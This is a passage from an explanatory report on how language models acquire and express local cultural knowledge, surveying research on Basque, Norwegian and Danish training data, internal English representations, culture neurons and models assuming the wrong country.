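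Overlap between answers is also an imperfect measure of transfer, because a model may have learned a fact separately from pages in both languages. *ECLeKTic* (2025) reduces this problem by drawing its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, so a correct answer in another language suggests that the model transferred the fact. A Danish version could use Danish Wikipedia articles that have no English counterpart.

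### Do models work in English internally?

One proposed explanation for the proficiency penalty is that models process every language in a form close to English. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Normally, it converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, showing which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

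Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. In one task, the model had to translate the French word *fleur* into Chinese. In the largest version, the first half of the 80 layers gave no meaningful word. The layers after that favoured the English word "flower", and only the last ten or so favoured the Chinese word. The team found similar patterns with German, French and Russian.

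Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model trained mostly on English. Most of the information in these layers did not directly affect the choice of the next word, so the researchers caution against saying that the model thinks in English and translates at the end.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the work to whole sentences, four newer models and Dutch. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English in the middle layers before the model produced the Dutch word, but this happened much less with small grammatical words. In Dutch, an English equivalent appeared first for 51% of the words generated by Llama 3.1 70B and 69% of those generated by Mixtral 8x22B. Some of these words, such as "water", are spelled the same in both languages.

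Observing English words inside the model doesn't prove that they affect the output, so Schut and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers as it wrote. They built a "steering vector" for a topic, such as animals, from the difference between those numbers on sentences about the topic and on other sentences. Adding this vector pushed the text towards the topic, and adding a second one pushed it towards the desired language. Topic vectors built from English sentences worked best, even better than those built from the language the model was writing in. If the model's concepts were fully language-neutral, the source language should not have mattered. But English sentences may simply give cleaner vectors, because the model has had more practice with English.

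In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the model's internal state so that it could no longer name a country's capital, and located the layers that carried the answer. These layers were similar across languages. When the researchers blended the internal states for an English prompt and its translation, the accuracy was roughly between the accuracies for the two languages. So models seem to store facts such as Canada's capital in a form shared across languages. But pages in every language mention Ottawa, so this doesn't show that a fact found only on Danish pages would be shared too.

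*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) makes the English stage look less certain. It compared the logit lens with a method that checks which language's typical internal patterns a state most resembles. The two methods often disagreed about the same state, and the logit lens found more English. Neither method found much English in Apertus, a more multilingual model. The team had expected instruction tuning to push models towards English internally, but found little change.

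An English-like middle stage could explain why models lose accuracy in other languages, since converting to and from it may introduce errors, but it doesn't explain a local-language advantage. If Danish and English questions led to the same concept, a fact about Denmark should be no easier to recall in Danish than in English. Either some local knowledge stays tied to the local language, or part of the measured advantage comes from the questions themselves.

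Many current models also use English in the reasoning they write before answering. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that five of six open models began their reasoning on Swedish questions in English at least 99.9% of the time. When the researchers trained two small models on reasoning rewritten in Swedish, both lost 5.5 points of accuracy on the Swedish questions. Medical questions depend little on culture, so the result might differ for questions about Danish customs. Zhang, Fei and colleagues found an advantage for the local language in models that answered without such reasoning, and it may not carry over to a model that reasons in English about a question asked in Danish.

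### Neurons that respond to Danish culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for local knowledge inside four open models and included Danish. A neuron here is one small unit of a model, which is active on some pieces of text and inactive on others. They first recorded how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. Then they calculated how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, using a measure called entropy:

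entropy = −Σ (share × log share)

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Danish tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the other five languages. Dividing each rate by the sum of all six gives Danish a share of 0.8 and each of the others 0.04. The entropy of these shares is 0.82, compared with 1.79 for a neuron equally active in all six languages. Namazifard and Galke labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific.

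The researchers repeated the procedure with texts chosen for their cultural content, such as proverbs, survey statements about values, stories and examples of polite speech, to identify neurons specific to each culture. On average, 56.7% of these were not also specific to the matching language, and the researchers call them "pure" culture neurons. Danish and Persian had more language and culture neurons than English.

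The intervention switched neurons off by setting their activity to zero. The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probability to the words in a text. Switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity on texts from that culture and had little effect on texts from other cultures. The pure culture neurons accounted for about 76% of this effect. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

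Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language. The experiment clearly shows that the neurons matter for the cultural texts, but it is less clear that they store cultural knowledge. Judging from the published examples, each culture's texts are in its own language and differ from Wikipedia in both style and subject. A neuron for informal Danish would respond to jokes and dialogue but hardly at all to an encyclopedia, so the procedure would label it as pure culture. English texts about Danish customs would have been a useful control, because they should activate a neuron for Danish culture but not one for informal Danish.

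Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can predict a Danish proverb without being able to explain it. A more direct test would be to switch off the Danish culture neurons and ask the same questions about Denmark in Danish and in English. If the neurons hold knowledge that doesn't depend on language, both scores should fall. If only the Danish score fell, that would suggest the knowledge is tied to Danish, as a local-language advantage requires.

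## Basque and Norwegian experiments: changing the training data

If models know little about a country because they were trained on too little text about it, adding more local text should improve their answers. SnakModel did improve after training on Danish text, but it was evaluated only in Danish, so better knowledge of Denmark was hard to separate from better Danish. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country avoided this problem by training models on Basque text and asking them about Basque culture in English.

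Basque, spoken in northern Spain and south-western France, has no known related languages. It makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, less than a tenth of Danish's share.

### Basque trivia and general trivia

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions from public Basque sources. About half are local, such as where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born or which province the town of Atxondo is in. The rest are general, such as who wrote the soundtrack for the James Bond films. Professional translators put all of them into English. The two halves come from the same sources and have almost the same mix of easy, medium and hard questions, which makes them easier to compare than two unrelated tests.

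The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English for the main models. The gaps come from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Local | General | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2 | 91.7 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.9 | 91.9 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.6 | 84.7 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 58.3 | 86.4 | 28.1 |
| Mixtral 47B | 57.4 | 82.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.1 | 82.4 | 27.3 |
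| Qwen 1.5 72B | 54.7 | 84.0 | 29.3 |
| Yi 34B | 54.1 | 83.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 | 77.7 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.7 | 76.4 | 30.7 |

As on the Danish citizenship test, lucky guesses raise these scores. With three options per question, the share of answers a model actually knows is:

known = (3 × score − 1) ÷ 2

By this formula, GPT-4 Turbo can answer about 58% of the local questions and 88% of the general ones without guessing, a gap of 29 points instead of 20. For Llama 2 70B, the shares are 24% and 67%.

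These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would surely score higher. The table mainly provides a baseline for the training experiment.

### Basque text, English questions

Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024), in *Latxa*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on 1.22 billion words of Basque, much of it news. They mixed in half a million English documents, because an early version without them had lost much of its general ability. The run covered about 10 billion tokens, or roughly two passes through the collection. BertaQA then compared the resulting Latxa models with the originals, again in English:

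| Size of Llama 2 | Local, before | Local, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.5 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| 13B | 43.6 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| 70B | 49.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 73.6 |

With 2,364 local questions, chance could move a score by only about two points, so the gains are real. Better English can't easily explain them. Llama 2 could already read the English questions, and the drop in its general scores suggests that training on Basque did not improve its English. The largest model's 13-point gain must therefore come mainly from facts that it learned in Basque and could then use in English.

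A test in Basque alone would have been harder to interpret. On that test, the largest model's local score rose by 27.5 points, from 37.4 to 64.9, but its general score also rose by 18. Basque news is unlikely to have taught the model that much about general topics such as James Bond, so it had mostly become better at reading the questions.

The gains vary widely by topic. In English, the largest model improved by 31 points on Basque language and literature, 22 on cinema and television, and 14 on society and traditions, but by less than four on geography and history. English pages probably cover Basque towns and wars better than Basque television. Knowing Basque itself is most likely to help with the questions on language and literature, although the translators discarded those that required it. Without that category, the average gain is still 11 points.

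### Could the model have seen the quiz?

The pages that supplied the questions have since gone offline, but Latxa's training text includes older web snapshots that might contain them. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the web for the exact wording of some questions and found nothing, which is only weak evidence that the questions were absent from the training text.

The general questions are a better check because they came from the same pages, so a model that had memorised the quiz should have improved on them too. Latxa instead got worse on them in English. Even in Basque, the language of the original quiz, the largest Latxa model scored 72.2% on the general questions, slightly below its 73.6% in English. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the local gain.

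*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes a different objection, that the local questions often contain Basque names, which reveal the culture in question and probably inflate the scores. This makes BertaQA a poor test of whether a model assumes the wrong country, but it doesn't explain why Latxa beat Llama 2, since both were tested on the same questions. Often all three options are Basque too, so recognizing which culture a question is about doesn't help a model answer, for example, whether Atxondo is in Biscay, Gipuzkoa or Navarre.

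Local names seem to cause trouble in translation. When software translated the Basque questions into English, the largest Latxa model got 46.3% of the local ones right, 16 points less than with the professional translation. On general questions, its score fell by only eight points. Developers who machine-translate text about a small country may lose some of the details they want the model to learn.

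### Basque text compared with translated instructions

The same research group later repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested separately two kinds of training data that developers usually combine. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained the model either on Basque running text or on a million example requests and answers in Basque. An English-centric Llama model had generated the examples in English, and the group's own Basque model had translated them.

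| Training added to Llama 3.1 8B | Local, in English | Local, in Basque | General, in English | Basque grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 43.7 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Translated instructions | 47.4 | 43.0 | 74.0 | 84.1 |
| Basque text | 61.7 | 65.7 | 76.1 | 92.5 |

Training on the translated instructions raised the model's Basque grammar score by ten points but did not change its knowledge of the Basque Country. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can improve in a language without learning about the people who speak it. The result is unsurprising, since the examples could contain little that a Llama model had not already produced in English.

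The instructions also provided less training than the running text, about 15% as much judging by the computing used. The Basque work, like the Danish, therefore can't fully separate the effect of local authorship from that of volume. But if any Basque text would help, even this smaller amount might have produced a small gain, whereas the local scores fell slightly.

Llama 3.1 also kept its general knowledge, whereas Llama 2 had lost some, so a model can evidently learn about the Basque Country without this loss.

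About 1,680 Basque speakers asked their own questions and made nearly 13,000 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers. They clearly preferred models that had trained on Basque text. A 70B version came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the quality of its Basque but fell behind GPT-4o in content.

*Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025), an outside comparison, was less favorable to Latxa. It ranked the 8B Latxa model third in Basque, behind Mistral's 24B model and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included reading comprehension, translation and spotting irony, which depend little on knowing the Basque Country. Training on local text seems to teach a model local facts more reliably than it improves the model overall.

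EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* describes a six-month grant of supercomputer time, starting in February 2026, to help the public model compete with newer closed ones. The blogger xezpeleta, who ranks models in Basque, notes that the university group has released another Latxa family, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and that general open models are also getting noticeably better at the language.

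### The Norwegian project: adding books and newspapers

In late 2023, Norwegian rights-holders asked their government to compensate them for the use of their works in training AI. The government told the National Library to find out how much such works contribute to that training. *The Mímir Project* (National Library of Norway, 2024) is the official summary of the resulting project, which shares its name with a later Danish model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the detailed scores.

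The team built a base collection of 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government documents, older books, computer code and newspapers that it had permission to use. An extended collection of 82 billion words added 18 billion from copyrighted books and 9 billion from restricted newspapers. The remaining 15 billion added words were mostly web text, code and Wikipedia, which the team included to keep the balance between languages. Comparing the two collections therefore doesn't isolate the effect of copyrighted works.

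All 17 models had seven billion parameters. The team trained one model from scratch on each collection, and two more that started from Mistral 7B, a mainly English model. The team then trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on each of nine selections of copyrighted text. The other four models were instruction-tuned versions of the first four.

The overall score sums nine skills. The table shows how it changed relative to the base model, along with the scores for two of those skills:

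| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Overall change | World knowledge | Norwegian language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% | 41.6 | 58.2 |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% | 41.1 | 52.5 |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.4% | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| Books originally in Norwegian | 13.4 | +3.4% | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% | 41.0 | 43.6 |
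| All books | 18.1 | +3.2% | 41.5 | 51.7 |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +5.2% | 41.5 | 52.1 |
| Nonfiction and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% | 41.9 | 54.5 |
| Original books and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.5% | 41.7 | 53.8 |

The model that trained on the whole extended collection from the start scored 6.7% above the base model.

Newspapers helped most for their size, and books by Norwegian authors helped more than translated ones. The comparison is not quite fair to the smaller selections. To give every model the same amount of training, the team repeated fiction and translated books more than five times but newspapers only about twice, and a model may learn little from a fifth pass over the same text. The base model also received no extra training, so differences between selections are more informative than differences from the base.

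The team measured cultural knowledge only as part of "world knowledge", a score that combines a set of elementary science questions with quizzes from the broadcaster NRK. That score barely changed, whichever text the team added. Mistral 7B, without any of the project's Norwegian training, scored 58.9, higher than all 17 models in the project. Since a mainly English model did best, the test probably measures little that is specific to Norway. The team has published the scores for each task, so someone could look at the NRK quizzes alone.

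The project is thus good evidence that newspapers and nonfiction improve a model's Norwegian, but very weak evidence about whether they improve its knowledge of Norwegian culture. Extra text may also have helped less than in the Basque experiment because Llama 2 had been trained on hardly any Basque, while the Norwegian base model had already been trained for about three passes over 40 billion words, including older Norwegian books and some newspapers.

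The benefit shrank further when training started from Mistral, with the extended collection raising the overall score by only 0.6%. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extra text matters less once a model has been trained on a lot of text, or that Mistral had already been trained on similar material. Both explanations are plausible, and Mistral's developers have not disclosed enough to decide between them.

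The project also wrote a set of nearly 5,000 native instructions, which Danish mostly lacks. Gulla, Liu and Zhang reused the set for a later family of Norwegian models and, in *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), count 3,611 examples about Norwegian culture. Training on the set raised the four models' world-knowledge scores by only 0.1 to 1.7 points, as one would expect from so little text.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

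The Basque gains fit an older finding about how often a fact must appear in a model's training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took English trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence.

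BLOOM, the largest model they tested at 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of a sample of these documents contained anything relevant to the question.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because people who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues then tested directly whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy. They trained one model on a large English web collection and a second on the same collection after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Deletion made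 little difference to questions that had only a few, because the first model hadn't learned those facts either.

The spacing of the documents matters as well as their number. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) builds on research that found that models struggle with a rare fact if too much other text separates its appearances, and that common facts tend to crowd out rare ones.

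More English web text wouldn't necessarily help. Kandpal and colleagues compared five English collections and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A larger collection of the same kind would therefore mostly repeat facts that are already common. Basque text has a different mix of facts. A local dance that English pages hardly mention may appear in Basque newspapers every summer, which would explain how a little over a billion words could have such a large effect.

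The frequency experiments are old and cover only English. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the later literature and concludes that larger models and datasets have improved average performance, but that failures on rare and cultural knowledge persist and remain poorly understood.

### Tracing answers back to the training text

Li and colleagues worked backwards from what a model writes about a culture to look for its source in the training text. They used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text anyone can search. For each of 110 cultures, they had it write 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing, from prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". Another model then picked out the dishes and garments mentioned.

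To decide whether a dish was a memorised association, they looked for documents that mention both the dish and the culture. A document had to be mainly about that culture, which they measured as:

signal = log₂(mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

If a page about smørrebrød mentions Denmark six times and other countries three times, its signal is log₂(6 ÷ 3) = 1. A page with a signal of 0 or higher counts as long as the dish and the culture appear within the 2,048 tokens that the model processes at once. If the page mentions Denmark three times and other countries five times, its signal is −0.74, and it counts only if the dish and the culture appear within about two sentences of each other.

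For each culture the model had linked to the dish, the researchers then divided the number of qualifying documents by the total number that mention the dish. They called the association memorised when one culture's share was far higher than the others'.

By this standard, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments were memorised. The rest included generic items that the model generated for more than half of all cultures, such as chicken or a T-shirt. They also included items from a different culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour, and vague descriptions, such as "robe".

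The more often a culture appeared in the training text, the more memorised items the model produced for it. For some rarely mentioned cultures, it produced none. Items from frequently mentioned cultures were also more likely to appear in answers about other cultures. Many of the wrong names on Daisy followed the same pattern.

The tracing is weaker evidence of cause than the Basque experiment, because nobody removed the documents and retrained the model. What counts as "memorised" also depends on the thresholds chosen, and a generic answer isn't always wrong, since Danes do eat chicken. Still, the tracing shows how a shortage of text affects ordinary writing, where the model fills in something common instead of the Danish dish.

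### What filters throw away

Developers clean web text before training, which could remove already scarce local knowledge. There is some evidence that cleaning removes local documents, but apparently no experiment has measured whether models know less as a result.

Filtering for the Latxa collection cut Basque Wikipedia from about 550,000 articles to 410,000 but removed only 3 million of its 54 million words, so the lost articles averaged about 20 words each. Most were presumably stubs, from which a model learns little fluent Basque. But a stub about a village may include its province, which is the kind of fact BertaQA tests.

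The Norwegian team scored documents by how well a simple model trained on Wikipedia could predict them, a common way to detect junk. Norwegian books, newspapers and government documents were so unlike Wikipedia that the team built separate scoring models for them. A developer who used only the Wikipedia model might have discarded much of the newspaper text that later proved most useful.

Automatic language identification also loses some training text. De la Rosa and colleagues found that their software had assigned many documents to the wrong language. In one of the Latxa sources, the language check removed about a third of the text, though some of that was surely not Basque.

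Filtering also helps, because web collections contain a lot of duplicated and machine-generated text, and the Latxa models learned their local facts from a filtered collection. It is still unclear how strict filters should be, and some developers, such as those of Apertus, discard most of their Danish documents. Training the same model on a strict and a lenient selection, then asking both versions local questions, would show how much local knowledge the model loses with strict filtering.

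### Do larger models make local text unnecessary?

Larger models learn more rare facts from the same data, so one could argue that small countries should wait for general models to grow. The best commercial scores lend this some support. Sainz and colleagues used questions in Basque to test two commercial models and two sizes of Llama 3.1, each size with and without training on Basque text. The Basque-trained versions also received English instructions.

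| Model | Local | General |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Basque text | 65.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Basque text | 77.7 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 93.5 |

Training on Basque text helped more than model size on local questions, but less on general ones. On local questions, the small model trained on Basque text beat a model almost nine times its size. It also won when the questions were in English, by 62.0 to 57.0, so its advantage didn't come only from reading Basque better.

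Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than any of the Basque-trained models without being built for Basque. That might be due to its size, better training methods or more Basque text. Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough to tell, so the score is hard to use as evidence that size can replace local text, though the reason may not matter to someone choosing an assistant.

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and calculated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had, to answer questions about rare facts well through size alone. This is not a forecast, because it extends a 2022 trend far beyond the data and models have since improved in ways other than size.

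The Basque results suggest that model size and local text work better together than either does alone. When questions were asked in English, where reading ability matters least, training on Basque text raised the 8B model's score on local questions by 11.5 points and the 70B model's by 17.7. The larger model learned more from the same newspapers and web pages, so local text may become more useful as models grow.

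## Answers that assume the wrong country

Training on local text can give a model facts about a small country, as it did in the Basque experiments, but the model may still answer as if the user lived somewhere else.

Suppose someone in Denmark asks a model in Danish, *Hvor mange sygedage har jeg om året?* ("How many sick days do I get a year?"). The model replies that it depends on the employer and that about a week of paid leave is typical. That is fair for the United States, but most salaried employees in Denmark receive their normal pay while ill, with no yearly allowance of days. The user asks again, adding *Jeg bor i Danmark* ("I live in Denmark"). If the model now gives the Danish rule, it had the fact but first assumed the wrong country. If it still describes a yearly allowance, it probably lacks the fact.

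### Naming the country

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compares how seven models answer when a question names the country and when only the language suggests it. Its first example is pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

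One benchmark has about 12,000 questions and covers Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question offers an American answer and one from another country. For example, one asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. In one version, only the language of the question hints at the country. In the other, the question is in English and begins with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

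Naming the country raised the share of fitting answers by 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger versions, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, gained 22 and 20 points. The largest gain was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya is a multilingual model. Some of these gains may come from the switch to English, which the models usually handle better.

The team later added a version with five options, one from each country. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the answer that fitted the country. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 20% with five.

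| Country | Two options, only language as a hint (%) | Two options, country named (%) | Five options, only language as a hint (%) | Five options, country named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 88.3 | 41.8 | 86.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 89.5 | 23.3 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 84.1 |
| United States | 59.9 | 89.5 | 21.9 | 84.8 |

When a question in English named no country, Gemma chose the American answer from the five options only 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. If a Turkish question offers only a Turkish and an American answer, every wrong answer is American, so a model that guesses at random will seem to favour the United States. Gemma's problem on this test was less that it defaulted to the United States than that it didn't consistently favour any country.

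### How much of the gap concerns culture?

About 60% of the benchmark's questions ask for the user's probable name or the city where the user probably lives. They test whether a model guesses the user's country from the language and require almost no knowledge of customs. Naming the country raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 42.6% to 100% on cities and from 60.7% to 90.9% on names.

The gain was smaller on questions about daily life. Another model wrote one set of these questions, covering food, traditions and laws, and the gain on that set was 23 points. The gain was 11 points, from 75.2% to 86.0%, on questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. These two figures are a better guide than the headline gap to how often a wrong assumption spoils an answer about customs.

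When no country was stated, GPT-4o declined to guess on 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. The benchmark counts these refusals as failures, but it is sensible for a model to say it can't tell where a user lives if the user hasn't said.

Real questions also contain more clues about the country. When the team put a single local word, such as "baguette" or "Istanbul", before the question, the gap shrank greatly for all models and languages. A Danish question that mentions *folkeskole* (the public primary and lower secondary school) or *SU* (the state student grant) should therefore be fairly safe. *Kroner* would help less, since Norway also uses kroner. The question about sick days is risky because every word in it has an ordinary American equivalent.

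### Changing the model from the inside

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the layers of Gemma 2 9B where the country affects the answer. They ran the model on a question in Russian, for example, and saved its internal state at one layer. They then copied that state into a run on the English version of the question and checked whether the answer became Russian. This worked best between about layers 23 and 30, both when the language implied the country and when the prompt named it.

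They next built steering vectors, the same kind of tool that Schut and colleagues used to push a text towards a topic:

vector = average state with "I live in Turkey" − average state without it

new state = old state + strength × vector

Adding the vector while the model wrote made its answers more local, even though the prompt named no country. With two options, the share of fitting answers rose from 56.0% to 70.1% for Turkey and from 59.7% to 67.2% for France. For the four countries other than the United States, adding the vector achieved between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain from naming the country. The team chose the layer and strength that gave the best scores, so these results probably overstate the effect somewhat.

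A vector built only from questions about names also worked on questions about cities. An average of the other countries' vectors helped too, even on questions with five options, where avoiding the American answer isn't enough to get the right one. So the model seems to have a fairly general way of representing "answer for the user's own country". But on the CulturalBench questions, the vectors built from translated prompts raised the score only from 75.2% to 76.9%. They were much better at changing the model's guess about where the user lives than at improving its answers about customs.

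Naming the country has a cost in open-ended writing. The team gave the models 24 prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, and sampled 30 replies to each. They measured how similar the replies were, with higher scores meaning less variety. GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts by Gemma 2 9B and judged which relied more on stereotypes. These are Gemma's scores:

| Language | Measure | No country named | Country named | Steered |
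|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Similarity | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |
| Turkish | Stereotyping | 0.003 | 0.222 | 0.103 |
| French | Similarity | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| French | Stereotyping | 0.006 | 0.192 | 0.267 |

Steering kept more variety than naming the country did, and it reduced stereotyping in every language except French. Both methods reduced variety only slightly, and for GPT-4o, naming the country hardly affected it. The stereotype scores are uncertain by up to 0.1, and they depend on one model's classification of clichés, which Turkish, French or Bangladeshi readers might disagree with.

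In the published samples, the vectors also sometimes produced customs from the wrong country. With the Turkish vector, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which the output attributed to Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. A Danish vector might likewise produce Swedish customs, but the study covered no Nordic language.

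### Does the language change the advice?

Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that language had a stronger effect in longer answers. Based on real conversations with ChatGPT, they wrote 20 requests for advice on topics such as sleep, investing and meal plans. Five small and medium-sized open models answered each request ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Another model scored the answers and rated those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower.

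The researchers translated some answers in both directions to check whether the scoring model was simply biased against Hindi. Answers written in English and translated into Hindi still scored higher than answers written in Hindi and translated into English, so the weakness was in the content of the Hindi originals.

They then translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each one to a culture. The model usually chose the culture associated with the original language. A slight leaning can show up more easily in a page of advice than in a choice between two names, which may explain why Gemma's choices seemed nearly random.

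The classification is weaker evidence than it looks. The model had to assign each answer to one of six cultures, which matched the six languages, and had no option for "none of these". The requests were also less neutral than Jain and Chopra intended. One is about a house that costs "75lacks", a misspelling of lakh, the South Asian word for 100,000.

A model's answers can change with the language of the question without moving towards the right country. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' moral judgements changed with the language but only partly matched the values of its speakers.

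In the closest study for Danish, *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to see whether the models agree more with American values or with those of the countries where each language is native. They caution that a model can communicate well in a language without representing its speakers' culture appropriately. Giving an American view on trust or religion could have the same cause as giving an American rule on sick pay, but only the second is a factual error.

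### Does later training favour the United States?

Models may learn to assume the wrong country during the training that follows pretraining. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* by comparing nine models at successive stages of training. All nine descended from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which are now obsolete. Some had only pretraining, some also had instruction tuning, and some also had preference training, which adjusts a model towards highly rated answers.

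In one test, models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which a player gives hints about it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before instruction tuning and preference training, the models guessed 5% to 8% of the words correctly, with a gap of only about one point between the dialects. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. In one case, instruction tuning raised Mistral's score by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference training added little to the gap, so the example answers used in instruction tuning had a larger effect than the ratings.

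The second test is closer to the question of a default country. Ryan and colleagues took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's. They then calculated:

relative agreement = agreement with another country − agreement with the United States

After preference training, this figure fell for China, Jordan and Nigeria but stayed about the same for Germany, Brazil and Australia. Denmark was not among the seven countries studied, and the figure for neighbouring Germany barely changed, so the study is weak evidence that preference training made models' opinions less Danish.

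Biased ratings don't always produce a biased model. Starling, a program that scores answers during preference training, rated almost every other country below the United States on 554 questions about countries. The language model trained with those scores did not show the same bias.

The same study found that later training often improved models' abilities in other languages, even when developers had meant it for English. One training set turned out to be 13% non-English, and the model trained on it improved in most of the languages tested. Another was 99.9% English, and the model trained on it got worse at finding answers in a text in six of nine languages.

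Newer evidence shows that later training matters, but not that it favours America. Jain and Chopra compared two models that different companies had built from the same version of Mistral Small. Sarvam-M, which an Indian company had adapted for India, gave better answers in English and Hindi, while Mistral's own Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and Gourru, 2025) used French moral dilemmas and found that preference training could easily push models towards either moral or immoral choices. A developer with enough Danish ratings could presumably push a model towards Danish norms the same way.

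Other causes could produce the same wrong answers. Pretraining on pages that never name their country might alone be enough to cause them, and models' internal use of English could add to the effect. The translated instructions that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found insufficient for Danish may also carry American assumptions. Veselovsky and colleagues included Llama 3.1 8B before and after its later training, so a similar comparison in Danish would be easy. Repeating it on the assistants most Danes use is harder, because companies rarely release the intermediate versions.

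### Dilemmas from Danish radio

Danish researchers are looking for material that could bring models closer to Danish ways of thinking. One possible source is *Sara og Monopolet*, a Saturday-morning programme on the public broadcaster DR in which three guests, often celebrities or politicians, advise listeners on their problems. In one case, a woman's boyfriend goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when she asks.

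For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026), Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues collected 3,023 dilemmas, with the guests' advice, from 347 episodes. They argue that norms depend on the situation in ways that a list of facts can't capture. Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport, for example, but find it acceptable when the train is late.

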